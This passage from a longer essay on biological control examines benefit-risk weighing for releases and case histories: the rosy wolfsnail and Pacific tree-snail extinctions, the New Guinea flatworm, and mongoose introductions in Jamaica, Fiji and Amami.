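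But the decline began too early for the rules of the 1990s to explain all of it. Cock and colleagues found that the number of insect introductions had fallen in every decade since the 1970s. Over the same period, a larger share of introductions led to establishment, so part of the decline may be due to practitioners choosing more carefully. Besides regulation, Wyckhuys and Zhou list research institutions losing capacity, interference from industry, and farming's growing dependence on chemicals as causes. The international network of crop research centres that once supported much of this work let go of its last active biological control expert.

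New Zealand has strict rules but saw no such decline. Since 1998, its law has allowed a release if the expected environmental benefits outweigh the expected harm. By 2017, regulators there had approved control agents against 11 weeds and four insects, a higher rate of approval than in other countries, and Heimpel and Cock found no sign of environmental harm. New Zealand is only one small country, but its record suggests that a regulator can be strict without stopping releases if the law also requires it to consider the benefits. Elsewhere, tighter rules probably deepened a decline that had already begun.

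### Weighing benefit against risk

Heimpel and Cock proposed a simple guide for regulators with two scales, the size of the possible benefit and the probability that the release will work. Under the guide, a regulator should accept more risk when both are high, as with a devastating pest and a promising natural enemy, and little or none when the pest is minor and success is unlikely. The guide doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or give a way to measure it.

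Heimpel, Abram and colleagues, in *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions* (2024), developed the idea into a model. It expresses both benefits and risks as effects on native biodiversity, so that a gain and a loss are in the same units. It includes four groups of organisms:

1. the control agent
2. the pest or weed that it is meant to suppress
3. the native species that would benefit if the pest declined
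4. the native species that the control agent might harm

The model weights each species in the third and fourth groups by a conservation value based on its vulnerability to extinction, its role in the ecosystem, and its cultural significance. It also includes indirect risk, which the researchers expect to come mainly from a control agent that feeds on its target without controlling it. Such an agent stays abundant and can support other predators, which then eat more native prey. The model combines these parts to estimate the release's net effect on native species.

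Heimpel and colleagues applied the model in retrospect to the vedalia beetle in the Galápagos, where field studies show which species the beetle could help or harm. The native plants that the scale was attacking stood to benefit. An endangered shrub would score highly for its vulnerability to extinction, and white mangrove for its role in the ecosystem, since it protects the coast and shelters endangered finches. The species at risk included the scale's root-feeding relative and any birds that eating the beetle might poison, although feeding trials suggested the danger to birds was minimal.

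Indirect risk varied from place to place. On the mangroves, the scale became so rare that surveyors recorded the beetle only twice in 26 months, and so few beetles could hardly have fed a larger population of predators. On the dune shrub, where the scale kept recovering, the beetles repeatedly became numerous. If control fails, therefore, the expected benefit disappears and the indirect risk grows.

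Using a single unit of measurement makes the calculation possible, but it leaves out most of what the cassava wasp achieved. The researchers suggest that on farms the model could count the native species that benefit when growers spray less, but it would still leave out hunger and lost income. In *Weighing consequences of action and inaction in invasive insect management*, Abram, Franklin and colleagues (2024) want decision-makers to consider many kinds of benefits and risks. Heimpel and Wyckhuys are co-authors.

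Their main argument is that doing nothing is also a decision, which regulators should assess as carefully as a release. An invading insect's effects can build up over time, so the harm from refusing a release may keep growing long after the application is closed. Jacques Brodeur, a co-author, describes non-intervention as one strategy alongside pesticides, genetic methods and natural enemies. Newswise's *Insect invasions* reports his view that all of these need further study and puts the annual cost of invasive insects, including control, at $165 billion.

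The cassava case complicates this argument, because the mealybug's damage fell by at least half before the wasp had any effect. Farmers responded to the pest even without official action, and an assessment that ignored their efforts would have exaggerated the harm of waiting.

### Where the calculation strains

Few of the probabilities are known. Past success rates are a starting point, but Heimpel and Cock admit that it is still difficult to predict whether a particular agent will work. The chance of harm is even harder to estimate, because assessors need to know which native species are present and how they are faring. Causton (2003) reported in *Ensuring compatibility of biological control of Icerya purchasi Maskell with conservation* that missing baseline data and a shortage of money had limited the research before the release in the Galápagos, which are among the most closely studied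 islands in the world. Assessors can still put a number on an unknown risk, but it may suggest more confidence than the evidence supports.

Comparing a saved crop with a lost native species is also difficult. Economists can put a price on clean water or a surviving species, and Heimpel and Cock recommend such methods because they would also reveal benefits that nobody now counts, such as lower greenhouse gas emissions from making and spraying less insecticide. But a price does not compensate for the harm, since a farmer's better harvest does not help a native moth. The University of Geneva's *Benefits do not balance costs of biological invasions* (2024) makes a similar objection to adding up the effects of invasive species, whose benefits and costs "coexist without offsetting each other".

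Extinction is the hardest loss to fit into the calculation. The benefits of saved harvests add up over 40 years, but the loss of a species is counted only once, so enough good harvests could make almost any extinction appear worthwhile. Giving vulnerable species extra weight makes this less likely, but large enough benefits can still outweigh any finite weight. One way to avoid this is to treat extinction separately and compare the risk of losing a species through a release with the risk of losing one through inaction.

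That comparison does not always favour caution. Postponing a release keeps the choice open, but that is useful only while the species under attack survive. Stored seed gave the wiliwili some protection during a long wait. The emerald ash borer, an invasive beetle, now threatens about 8 billion ash trees in North America, and researchers are using its natural enemies against it. Daniel Gruner, an entomologist who studies the programme, told Undark that most people accept some possible harm to native insects because losing the ash trees would probably be far worse.

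## The rosy wolfsnail and the Pacific tree snails

Between 1955 and 1993, people released the rosy wolfsnail in 27 island groups and mainland countries, nearly always as a biological control for the giant African snail (*Lissachatina fulica*, or *Achatina fulica* in older papers). Native snails then died out on many of those islands, including islands in the Pacific. How much this should count against biological control depends on whether the wolfsnail caused the extinctions and whether farmers benefited from the releases.

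### How the giant African snail spread

The giant African snail comes from East Africa and eats living plants, including vegetables. People had taken it to Madagascar before 1800, to Mauritius by 1824 and to India by 1847. Williams wrote in *Life-History Studies of East African Achatina Snails* that it was mainly the Japanese who carried it to the Pacific islands, as food and medicine.

The giant African snail entered Hawaii at least twice in 1936, by mail and in baggage from Japan. Davis and Butler (1964) record in *Introduced Enemies of the Giant African Snail, Achatina fulica Bowdich, in Hawaii* that nobody noticed these arrivals. The snails bred at a hatchery on Maui and later on Oahu, and by the time they were discovered in 1938, enough had escaped to found colonies on both islands. By the 1950s, wet lowland parts of Oahu had an estimated 60 to 80 snails per square metre.

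Tahiti's infestation began in 1967, when snails escaped from a farm that bred them for food. Within six years they had reached four neighbouring islands. On one of these, Moorea, they got into houses, and people once took two wheelbarrow-loads off the walls of a single home.

Giant African snails also frightened people because they can carry rat lungworm, a parasite that causes a form of meningitis. Tillier and Clarke, in *Lutte biologique et destruction du patrimoine génétique*, an article on France's Pacific territories, thought the fear was exaggerated. Other foreign snails that had been common for more than a century also transmitted the disease, and cases in Nouméa, the capital of New Caledonia, had fallen while the giant snails were multiplying. The wolfsnail also carries the parasite. In Hawaii, researchers found it in 21 percent of wolfsnails and 11 percent of giant African snails.

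People can sometimes remove a new colony, as Florida did with one that began in 1966, but that work lasted until 1975 and took more than 67,000 hours of labour and $700,000. Officials in Hawaii decided that chemicals and other direct methods would cost too much, so they looked for a predator instead.

### The Hawaiian programme

Between 1948 and 1963, Hawaii's agriculture board imported 30 species that eat snails, 19 of them snails and the rest beetles. After quarantine studies, the board released 21 of the species, and at least five became established. In 1955 it released 616 wolfsnails from Florida at three sites on Oahu. Within three years, collectors had gathered 12,000 from these areas to start colonies across Oahu, on other Hawaiian islands and abroad. In *Recent Introductions for Biological Control In Hawaii-III*, a paper presented in December 1957, Davis called the wolfsnail the most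 promising of the ten snail predators released by then.

Little research supported that judgement. Tests before a release often showed only that a wolfsnail would eat a giant African snail. To reduce a population, a predator also has to kill snails faster than the survivors can replace them, which depends on how many predators there are, how much each one eats and how quickly the prey breeds. The tests seldom measured these factors, and they often left out native snails.

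The board did not know what it was releasing, either. Meyer, Yeung and colleagues (2017), in *Two for one*, compared the genes and anatomy of wolfsnails in Hawaii and concluded that they belonged to at least two species, one of them possibly new to science. Both also live on Tahiti, Moorea and Raiatea. Of the 112 wolfsnails that a biologist examined on Raiatea in 1991, 60 percent were of the second species. For decades people had shipped and recorded the two as one species, so what they learned about the diet or climate tolerance of one may not hold for the other.

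Malacologists, the zoologists who study snails and their relatives, had warned from the start that the wolfsnail would attack native snails, and by 1969 it was clear to them that the Hawaiian releases had been an ecological disaster. Governments elsewhere kept releasing it. The malacologist J. B. Burch warned the agricultural services in French Polynesia in 1970, but the South Pacific Commission, a regional advisory body, recommended the wolfsnail, and Tahiti received it in 1974. On 16 March 1977, it was released in an orange plantation at Paopao on Moorea with the approval of two government agencies. According to Tillier and Clarke, the public was pressing the agricultural services to act. In New Caledonia, the wolfsnail was introduced a second time despite strong warnings from another malacologist, Philippe Bouchet.

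### A fast hunter and slow-breeding prey

A wolfsnail hunts by following other snails' slime trails, even up trees. It swallows small snails whole and eats larger ones in pieces. On Moorea, biologists put four native tree snails in a plastic lunch box with one wolfsnail, and within 24 hours it had eaten all four, leaving only their shells.

The four belonged to *Partula*, a genus of tree snails found on high islands across the Pacific. *Partula* snails bear live young one at a time, several weeks apart. *Partula taeniata*, from Moorea, takes almost a year to mature and then produces 16 to 18 young a year. Hawaii's tree snails reproduce even more slowly. *Achatinella mustelina* matures at three to five years and has about seven young a year, so a wolfsnail has years to find each one before it can breed. Long-term studies of the Hawaiian species found that even a slight rise in the death rate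 could drive a population to extinction.

Tree snails also hardly move. A *Partula* population spreads 1 to 10 metres a year, while the wolfsnail crossed Moorea at about 1.2 kilometres a year. The tree snails therefore could not escape it and had little chance of recolonising a valley once it had passed. Mathematical models of wolfsnail predation predict that a *Partula* population will be gone within three years of first contact.

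*Evolution and Extinction of Land Snails on Oceanic Islands* (Chiba and Cowie, 2016) traces this weakness to the islands' history. In Japan's Ogasawara Islands, only birds and crabs preyed on the native *Mandarina* snails. Their relatives in central China live with snail-eating beetles, mammals, flatworms, snakes, slugs and other snails, and some have evolved spines or narrowed shell openings that seem to keep predators out. *Mandarina* snails lay at most ten eggs and take two years to mature, while related snails on the Japanese mainland lay more than 20 and can mature in a year. Chiba and Cowie caution that nobody knows whether island snails in general breed more slowly than mainland ones.

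Islands in the western Indian Ocean offer a rough check on this explanation, because their native snails evolved alongside native predatory snails. The wolfsnail has lived on Mauritius since about 1960. It eats native snails there and seems to prefer them, but nobody has clearly shown that it made them decline.

### Moorea from 1977 to 1987

Moorea is only about 12 kilometres across, but it had seven species of *Partula*. Biologists studying how new species form had been mapping which ones lived in each valley since the early twentieth century, so they could track the losses in unusual detail when the wolfsnail arrived.

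In 1982 they went back to valleys in the northeast where they had collected large samples in 1967 and 1980. The wolfsnail had reached these valleys, and nearly all the *Partula* were gone. *Partula aurantia*, which lived nowhere else, had died out in the wild. The only living *Partula* were a few scattered *P. exigua* and some of its hybrids, and nobody could explain how they had survived.

Clarke, Murray and Johnson (1984), in *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control*, used these observations to forecast when the tree snails would go extinct. They mapped the edge of the wolfsnail's range in 1980 and 1982, calculated how fast it was spreading, and compared its expected advance with the range of each tree snail. This gave an extinction year for almost every species and subspecies, the latest being 1986 or 1987. They saw no way to stop the wolfsnail on islands where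 it was established. They urged governments and farmers not to introduce it anywhere else, and set up breeding colonies of the tree snails in their laboratories.

The forecast for the island as a whole was right. *The Extinction of Partula on Moorea* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 1988) describes a search of 16 valleys in June and July 1987. The searchers climbed to the ridge in four valleys, in case some snails had survived at the top, and visited three others that seemed isolated enough to have escaped. They found wolfsnails in all seven of these valleys and no living *Partula* in any of the 16. Clarke had seen the last wild ones in November 1986. *P. exigua*, the puzzling survivor of 1982, was lost completely because it was the only one of the seven species with no animals in captivity. Biologists have since found a few small remnants of *P. taeniata* on Moorea and a single snail closely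 related to *P. suturalis*.

### Evidence that the wolfsnail was responsible

The match between forecast and outcome is strong evidence, but the forecasters had assumed that the wolfsnail was the cause. Something else moving through the forest at the same speed, such as a disease, would have fitted the dates equally well. Island snails had also been dying out for centuries before anyone released a wolfsnail.

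Biologists saw no sign of a decline in the *Partula* until the wolfsnail arrived. In the 1960s and 1970s, they found between 3,500 and 12,600 adults per hectare on Moorea, and between about 760 and 13,200 on Tahiti. However, nobody had measured densities before 1962.

Islands that the wolfsnail reached late are a better test, because any cause affecting the whole archipelago should have killed their snails too. In 1987 Huahine had no wolfsnails, and Murray and colleagues found its tree snails flourishing even though local people collected two of the species for jewellery. They hoped that the trade's value might help a campaign to keep the wolfsnail out, but it arrived around 1992. *From 61 species to five* (Coote and Loève 2003) reports that a search of Huahine in December 2000 found only empty shells, and estimates that the island's three *Partula* species had disappeared by about 1997.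 Old shells soon lose their colour, so the jewellery trade collapsed. Many village women lost their livelihoods, and the artisans' association closed.

*Partula hyalina* lived on several of the Austral Islands, farther south. Agricultural officials introduced the wolfsnail to Tubuai in 1985, and by 2003 *P. hyalina* had retreated to the western side of the island. It remained widespread on three neighbouring islands without wolfsnails.

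Tree snail survival also varies with altitude. The wolfsnail doesn't settle permanently where temperatures fall below about 10°C, which on most of these islands means above 1,000 to 1,200 metres. On Tahiti, partulids (*Partula* and its close relatives) survive mainly in cloud forest above 1,000 metres. Tahiti's valleys still had large tree snail populations as late as 1970, so land clearance, which also affects the lowlands first, could explain this pattern only if it destroyed those populations in the few years after the wolfsnail arrived.

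A small number of partulids survived in Tahiti's valleys, but the species that had been most common did not. Between 1906 and 1909 the American biologist Henry Crampton collected 24,085 *Partula* there. Almost four-fifths were *P. otaheitana*, and fewer than 6 percent were *P. clara* or *P. hyalina*. *Partulids on Tahiti* (Coote 2007) reports that a 2004 survey of nearly 70 valleys found no *P. otaheitana*, and that the only *Partula* still living there were *P. clara* and *P. hyalina*. If the valleys had become worse places for snails in general, the most common species should have had the best chance of surviving. In Crampton's dissections, the two rarer species carried markedly more eggs and embryos at a time, which suggests that they survived because they bred faster and so could withstand more predation.

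This evidence has gaps. Nobody knows how long each species carries its young, so a larger brood may not mean more births per year. *P. hyalina* also has a white shell and tolerates sunny clearings, which the wolfsnail may avoid. And fast breeders would cope better with any new cause of death, including disease.

The closest thing to an experiment was an accident on Moorea. Biologists had reintroduced captive-bred *Partula* to the island in a plot surrounded by a barrier. The barrier failed, wolfsnails got in, and every tree snail in the plot died.

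### Losses that the wolfsnail does not explain

Chiba and Cowie name habitat loss as the main cause of land snail extinctions on oceanic islands. Polynesian settlers in Hawaii cleared lowland forest long before Europeans arrived in 1778, and Europeans later brought goats, pigs and two more rat species. In the Gambier Islands, in southeastern French Polynesia, only two of 36 endemic snail species remain, mostly because of habitat loss, and nobody has recorded a wolfsnail there. Tillier and Clarke blamed carnivorous ants, which Europeans had accidentally introduced, for destroying almost an entire family of several hundred Polynesian snail species between 1900 and 1960.

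Partulids have also declined where no wolfsnails had been found. On Savaii and Upolu, the main islands of Samoa, they appeared to be in decline by 1994, before anyone had recorded either the wolfsnail or the snail-eating flatworm that officials brought there later. In the Marquesas, northeast of Tahiti, three islands that had plenty of partulids in 1995 lost most of them afterwards, though surveyors had not found wolfsnails there. The flatworm may have been responsible, since it was abundant on one of the three islands by 2011, but nobody knows when it arrived.

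The wolfsnail's effect is hardest to judge in Hawaii, which had more than 750 native land snail species and now has about 290. Many of the others were probably gone before the wolfsnail was introduced in 1955. Death rates among the surviving tree snails rose when wolfsnails were present, and fenced reserves have stopped declines. But the fences keep out rats as well as wolfsnails, so the reserves don't show how much of the decline each predator caused.

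In the Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, the evidence that the rosy wolfsnail caused the decline of native tree snails is as strong as field evidence is likely to get, because biologists had maps and counts of the tree snails from before it arrived. In Hawaii, it was clearly a major cause among several. On many other islands, nobody surveyed the tree snails until after they had declined, so the case against the wolfsnail there rests largely on what happened on Moorea.

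### A natural collapse that passed for control

The wolfsnail's sponsors could cite real declines in the pest. At the end of 1965, the Hawaiian officials Davis and Krauss reported that giant African snails were still declining in many parts of Oahu where they had been abundant. University of Hawaii researchers Nishida and Napompeth (1975) collected the empty shells that had accumulated across the island and used their sizes to work out how the snails had died. Because few of the shells were small, they inferred that predators had been eating the young snails.

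But giant African snails tend to multiply rapidly after reaching an island and then decline on their own. Tillier and Clarke described the same pattern throughout the French Pacific territories. In Sri Lanka, where the snail arrived in 1900, people were reporting declines by 1910, about four decades before the first wolfsnails. Nobody has established the cause. Sick snails often have pale skin lesions and carry a bacterium, but it lives almost everywhere and may be harmless to them. A study of the link between this disease and falling numbers became hard to interpret because wolfsnails invaded the population being studied.

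When a pest population booms and then collapses on its own, almost any control agent looks effective. The public demands action when the pest is at its worst, so officials release a predator near the peak. Numbers fall soon afterwards, and anyone comparing counts from before and after the release will conclude that the predator worked.

This seems to have happened on Aguiguan, a small island in the Marianas, in the western Pacific. In 1950, officials released another predatory snail there, *Gonaxis kibweziensis*. A survey in 1952 estimated that the island had about 1,122,500 giant African snails. Two years later, an expedition estimated 37,600, a fall of 97 percent, and by 1961 the giant snails appeared to be extinct there. People took this as evidence that *Gonaxis* worked, but observers had reported mass deaths of giant snails in the Marianas in 1950, before any predator arrived. The biologist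 who made the 1952 estimate had found so many empty shells that he thought the giant snail had already passed its peak in the islands. The giant snail also vanished from Pagan, farther north, where nobody had introduced a predator. *Gonaxis* may have killed some of Aguiguan's snails, but the counts cannot show that it killed many, because nobody made similar counts on a comparable island without the predator.

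Moorea did provide such a comparison. Its giant African snails peaked in 1978, the year after the wolfsnail's release, and then declined. Clarke and colleagues found that they had also declined in valleys the wolfsnail had not reached, and on Huahine, which then had no wolfsnails. The large numbers of empty, unbroken shells suggested an epidemic. The same comparison implicates the wolfsnail in the loss of the *Partula*, which vanished where it had arrived, but undermines the claim that it controlled the giant snails.

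The Hawaiian studies had no sites without predators and did not rule out disease or other enemies. Mead found one such enemy, a flatworm already living in Hawaii that attacked giant African snails in groups and also killed wolfsnails. He removed 51 worms from a single giant African snail 50 millimetres long. In *Can snails ever be effective and safe biocontrol agents?*, Cowie concluded that nobody had shown the wolfsnail to control the giant African snail anywhere.

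Officials released wolfsnails in Bermuda in 1958 and 1960 to control two Mediterranean snails that damaged crops, partly because a natural collapse in Hawaii had been mistaken for successful control. Neither pest came under lasting control. Bermuda's endemic *Poecilozonites* snails began to decline in the 1960s, possibly because of the wolfsnail, and by 2004 the last two species seemed close to extinction.

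Other claims of success in biological control are open to the same doubt if they rest on counts made before and after a release. Heimpel and Cock's tally covers only insects and weeds, so it excludes the giant African snail, but some of its entries may depend on similar records. The best-studied successes have better evidence, such as the Australian cage trials with cottony cushion scale. Before the wolfsnail's release, no one seems to have tested it on the giant African snail in a comparable experiment.

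The wolfsnail did not control the giant African snail, so it brought almost no benefit to offset its harm. The giant African snail damages crops, and it may also harm native species, which would be another reason to control it. Meyer, Hayes and Meyer (2008) reported in *Giant African snail, Achatina fulica, as a snail predator* that they saw it eating slugs at two sites on Oahu, and suggested that it might threaten native snails.

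### What the published tolls count

The most widely quoted figure, 134 extinctions, covers land snails on islands worldwide. According to Chiba and Cowie, researchers who reviewed the literature and consulted specialists judged 400 land snail species extinct on oceanic islands. Of these, 234 had lived on islands where people introduced the wolfsnail. The researchers thought it highly likely that the wolfsnail was ultimately responsible for 134 of those extinctions, and did not blame it for the other 100. The figure is the sum of many expert judgements, some much better supported than others.

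Coote and Loève's title refers only to partulids in the Society Islands. By 2001, five of the 61 species there remained in the wild, and 12 of the other 56 were still alive in zoos and laboratories. Later searches found small wild populations of four more species, so at least nine survived in the wild.

A third figure, 30 species, also refers to Society Islands partulids but includes only extinctions that biologists attribute to the wolfsnail. Differences in classification probably explain part of the gap between 30 and 56. Early biologists described 11 species of *Partula* on Moorea alone, and later biologists cut the number to seven by moving two to another genus and treating two as local forms.

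Adding these figures would count many of the same snails more than once. None of the figures include species that went extinct before anyone had described them. Chiba and Cowie think Pacific islands had many such species, though most probably died out when people cleared the forests, long before the wolfsnail came.

### The New Guinea flatworm

When the wolfsnail failed to control the giant African snail, some officials tried *Platydemus manokwari*, a flatworm from New Guinea that eats snails and climbs trees to reach them. The first official release put 150 worms on the Philippine island of Bugsuk in 1981 and 1982. A year later, workers counted giant African snails and found 84 percent alive in areas without flatworms, compared with 26 percent in an area with them. The release team concluded that the flatworm could control the pest, but they did not consider other causes of the difference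 or check whether it lasted. The flatworm had also reached Manila by 1985, and a 1987 review of pest control in the Pacific credited it with controlling the snails there, but giant African snails were still abundant around the city decades later.

In the Maldives, where officials released the flatworm in 1985, the giant snail declined at four of the six sites where the flatworm settled. The snail also declined at some sites without flatworms, and it is still present in the islands.

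The best evidence that the flatworm suppresses the giant African snail comes from the Ogasawara Islands, where snail numbers crashed after 1985. By 2001 they had recovered to 38 percent of their peak on Hahajima, which has no flatworms, but they stayed at about 8 percent on Chichijima, which does. Other differences between the two islands could explain this, but it is consistent with the flatworm slowing the snail's recovery.

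According to Chiba and Cowie, Chichijima had 25 native land snail species in the 1980s. The flatworm spread across the island from the early 1990s, and 16 of these species died out there within 25 years. Only three native species still live alongside the worm. Maps of the *Mandarina* snails show their ranges shrinking as the flatworm advanced. By 2014 only one *Mandarina* species remained, on two small peninsulas that the worm had not yet reached. None of the 13 foreign snail species disappeared, and some spread.

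Only three planned introductions of the flatworm by officials are well documented, those in the Philippines, the Maldives and Samoa. People have moved it much more often by accident, in soil and on plants, boots and building machinery. It probably reached Guam before anyone had proposed using it for biological control, so the practice is responsible for only part of its spread. It now lives in 28 island groups and on the mainland of Asia and North America. Recorded invasions have risen from two in the 1970s to 17 since 2010, though some of the increase may reflect greater publicity. It was first recorded in Florida in 2012, and by 2015 native *Liguus* tree snails were dying in large numbers in some of the places it had invaded.

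On Guam, the flatworm may have eliminated the wolfsnail. Wolfsnails were common enough there in 1984 for people to collect and ship to Samoa, but by 1992 nobody could find any.

These results have not stopped people from spreading the wolfsnail and the flatworm. Someone released wolfsnails on Futuna, in the central Pacific, in 1993 despite a ban, and people have continued to move them within island groups. In the Solomon Islands, where the giant African snail has been spreading since 2006, the government's biosecurity agency has promoted the flatworm as a remedy and carried it to new areas.

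Mountains have protected the remaining tree snails from the wolfsnail, but they may not protect them from the flatworm. Laboratory experiments suggest that the flatworm can survive at temperatures between 10 and 32°C. It has already reached 1,000 metres on Tahiti, and in New Guinea it lives at 1,558 metres, higher than the tallest peak on Moorea.

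## Mongooses and cane toads

The wolfsnail destroyed native species and did little or nothing to the pest it was meant to control. The small Indian mongoose (*Urva auropunctata*, or *Herpestes javanicus* in some papers) is harder to judge, because it did kill rats. In their worldwide review of its effects, *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species* (2007), Hays and Conant counted at least 45 islands where people had released it between 1872 and 1979, and every release they could document was deliberate.

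### Espeut's nine mongooses

In 1871 rats were doing unusual damage to the sugar cane on Spring Garden, William Bancroft Espeut's estate in Jamaica. Most estates spent £200 to £300 a year on poison, traps, dogs and ratcatchers, and still lost far more than that in ruined cane. Lewis reports in *Rats and the Mongoose in Jamaica* (1953) that a large estate lost about a fifth of its produce, and that ratcatchers on one estate killed as many as 20,000 rats a year at a penny a head.

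Planters had already tried several predators. Ferrets died from chigoes, fleas that burrow into the skin. Where ants from Cuba thrived, they killed young rats, but also chickens, puppies and calves. In 1844 Anthony Davis imported about two dozen cane toads from Barbados, where people thought them useful against young rats. In Jamaica they proved worthless against rats and ate chickens and eggs.

Espeut, in *On the Acclimatization of the Indian Mungoos in Jamaica* (1882), set out his reasons for trying the mongoose. His wife had kept one as a pet in Ceylon and had often seen it kill rats. A ship's captain told him that a mongoose had cleared his vessel within weeks, and friends who had lived in India also recommended it. None of them could tell him what wild mongooses would eat on an island full of ground-nesting birds. After he had pressed the colonial government for permission, four males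 and five females arrived from India on 13 February 1872. They cost him £9, and he let them go on his estate in four groups. (Other planters bought captive-bred mongooses from London, which one owner described as "literally afraid of a rat".)

Espeut also poorly understood the pest he was trying to control. He blamed most of the damage on the "cane-piece rat", which he thought was probably native. Holmes, in *A plague of weasels and ticks* (2023), identifies this animal as the Jamaican rice rat and suggests that the larger, non-native brown rat may already have been driving it to extinction. Naturalists at the time disagreed about which rats were eating the cane. Hawaii's officials later made a similar mistake when they failed to identify their predator, the wolfsnail.

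Espeut reported that the rats were doing less damage within six months. Within two years he had almost stopped paying for ratcatching, and after that his losses were very small. Neighbours who had laughed at him bought mongooses that local people had trapped on his land, at first for £1 each. He estimated the benefit to Jamaica at more than £150,000 a year.

Others gave lower figures. Daniel Morris, the government botanist, estimated at least £100,000, and Lewis cites an estimate of about £45,000 for the same period. Lewis also cites an estimate that rats had cost the whole island at least £100,000 a year before the mongoose came, so Espeut's figure can be right only if the true cost was much higher than that minimum. Espeut's best statistics were for cocoa exports, which rose from 311 hundredweight in 1875 to 3,304 in 1880. He said rats had previously made the crop impossible to grow. But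 exports also depend on how many trees growers plant, and he offered no comparison with a district that had no mongooses.

### Day hunters and night rats

Mongooses evidently catch rats even though they are active only by day and rats are mainly nocturnal. People in Hawaii often say that this difference in hours is why the mongoose failed, but Hays and Conant found that most published accounts contradict that conclusion. Reports on Hawaiian cane fields from 1925, 1930 and 1945 describe the mongoose as an excellent ratter, which planters stopped needing when rat poisons improved. A 1931 study in Trinidad found few rats in cane fields where they had been a major pest before the 1870s. In Fiji, a researcher who examined 4,404 mongoose droppings found that rats were the most common food in those from cane fields.

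Mongooses did not control rats everywhere. On St Croix, in the Virgin Islands, rats were still destroying a quarter of the crop in some cane fields in the early 1950s, and one count found as many as 50 roof rats per hectare. The mongooses' uneven success probably depended more on where the rats nest than on when they are awake. Norway rats (also called brown rats) nest on the ground, and roof rats nest in trees. A census on St Croix and Jamaica found fewer Norway rats and more roof rats in mongoose habitat, and in Puerto Rico Norway rats were common only in towns without mongooses.

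Lewis wrote that Jamaica's rats had moved into the coconut trees to escape the mongoose. Hays and Conant doubt that the rats changed their habits, since roof rats also nest in trees on islands without mongooses. More likely, the mongoose reduced the number of rats that nested on the ground but not those that nested in trees. If so, how much a planter benefited would have depended on which species was eating his crop.

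Mongooses also don't depend on rats for food. In surveys from St Croix, Puerto Rico, Fiji and Hawaii, invertebrates made up between 44 and 70 percent of their diet and mammals between 3 and 29 percent. The vedalia beetle's numbers collapsed when it ran out of scale insects, but mongooses could live on cockroaches, crabs, lizards and fruit when rats became scarce. They remain extremely numerous. Hays and Conant radio-tracked seven females on Oahu and found that their home ranges averaged 1.4 hectares, whereas a carnivore of that size would be expected to use 26 to 115.

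There is much less evidence for the islands where people released mongooses to control venomous snakes. These included three islands in Croatia, where the target was the horned viper, and Okinawa in Japan, where it was a pit viper called the habu. By 2007, nobody had studied how the mongooses had affected the snakes in either place.

### Losses in Fiji and the Caribbean

In 1883 sugar planters took mongooses from Jamaica to Hawaii and to Viti Levu, the largest island in Fiji. They meant to release them on four Hawaiian islands, but somebody kicked the crate for Kauai off the dock, and the mongoose apparently never became established there.

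In Fiji, the barred-wing rail, a ground-nesting bird, was common in 1875 but disappeared within a few years of the mongoose's arrival. Four other ground-living birds and the two largest skinks vanished from every Fijian island with mongooses but survived on islands without them. Two ecologists walked transects through a range of habitats on 18 Pacific islands, seven of them with mongooses, and found nearly 100 times as many day-active lizards on the islands without mongooses.

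The mongoose may not have caused all of that difference. Planters took it to sugar-growing islands, which may also have lost more forest. In *The Effect of the Small Indian Mongoose*, Morley and Winder (2013) accounted for habitat and environmental quality on 16 small Fijian islands, half of which had mongooses. They recorded 9,055 birds of 45 species and concluded that mongooses had harmed three ground birds, the banded rail, the purple swamphen and the Pacific black duck. The rail and the swamphen were among the four birds in the earlier reports, so the evidence for their losses is no longer only anecdotal.

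One researcher tested the mongoose's effect directly by putting five pairs on a Caribbean island of 5.5 hectares. Within a year a ground lizard had disappeared. Geckos and cactus moths then became more common, apparently because the lizard was gone, and the prickly pear population crashed. The experiment began with about two mongooses per hectare, a realistic density, since *Unraveling the Gut Microbiome of the Invasive Small Indian Mongoose* gives a range of one to more than ten per hectare in the Caribbean. But the lizards could not escape on such a small island, so the experiment does not show how often mongooses have this effect.

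Across all these islands, Hays and Conant attribute only three extinctions to the mongoose with any confidence: the barred-wing rail, the Jamaica petrel and a snake called the Hispaniola racer. They see room for doubt about each. They rejected several older claims because the species had last been recorded before the mongoose arrived. The St Croix racer was last officially sighted 25 years before the mongoose reached its island, and the Jamaican poorwill, a bird, was last recorded in 1859.

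Some later papers are less cautious. *The globally invasive small Indian mongoose Urva auropunctata is likely to spread* repeats a suggestion that mongooses helped eliminate the black racer from Jamaica, although Hays and Conant had listed that snake as surviving in low numbers. *Impact of Non-Native Terrestrial Mammals*, a paper about Newfoundland, attributes the "decline or extinction" of 14 of 16 Caribbean skink species to the mongoose. The phrase does not distinguish extinct species from those that only became scarcer.

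Hays and Conant think the number of extinctions is low because the mongoose came late. Rats, cats, dogs and people had already destroyed much of the islands' wildlife, and the species that remained had survived other predators. Some species also changed their habits. By 1921 naturalists thought the bridled quail dove had died out on St Croix, but it had moved its nests from the ground into trees and later became fairly common.

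The local losses are better documented than the extinctions. The Antiguan racer disappeared from Antigua itself, and two other snakes from Martinique and St Lucia, but all three survive on small neighbouring islands without mongooses. The snakes have little chance of returning while the mongooses remain.

Mongooses also endanger people. On several Caribbean islands, including Cuba, Puerto Rico and Grenada, they carry rabies and can pass it on by biting.

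### Thirty mongooses on Amami

Amami, a forested Japanese island of 712 square kilometres, has many species that live nowhere else, including the Amami rabbit. In 1979, people released 30 mongooses there to control the habu, a snake. *Evaluating the “recovery level” of endangered species without prior information* reports that the island had between 5,400 and 6,800 mongooses by 2000, and that it is still unclear whether they reduced the number of habu.

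No one had counted the native animals before the release, so researchers compared places at different distances from the release points. Seven species of native vertebrate were scarcer close to those points, where mongooses were most numerous. The researchers think predation was the most likely cause. Other differences between the areas could produce the same pattern, but this comparison is stronger evidence than most because the mongooses had spread from known places. This release came nearly a century after Espeut admitted in print that his mongooses were reducing Jamaica's ground-nesting birds.

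### The planters' gain and the islands' loss

Jamaica's governor appointed a commission on the mongoose in 1890. According to Lewis, some of its members concluded that the harm to the island as a whole outweighed the benefit to the planters. After the native wildlife, the main victims were peasants and small landowners, whose poultry the mongooses ate. The commissioners accepted that the release had worked in the cane fields, where there were far fewer rats. Lewis cautions that they relied largely on planters' statements and had no wildlife surveys.

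Jamaicans also blamed the mongoose for a plague of ticks, believing it had eaten the birds and lizards that kept the ticks down. This may be true, but in 1891 a Dr Phillippo suggested that the ticks had come with cattle from Central America. By 1896 people were reporting that ticks had begun to kill the mongooses, and British officials and naturalists took this as a sign that the balance of nature was returning. Holmes regards this as a rationalization that let them overlook the permanent damage.

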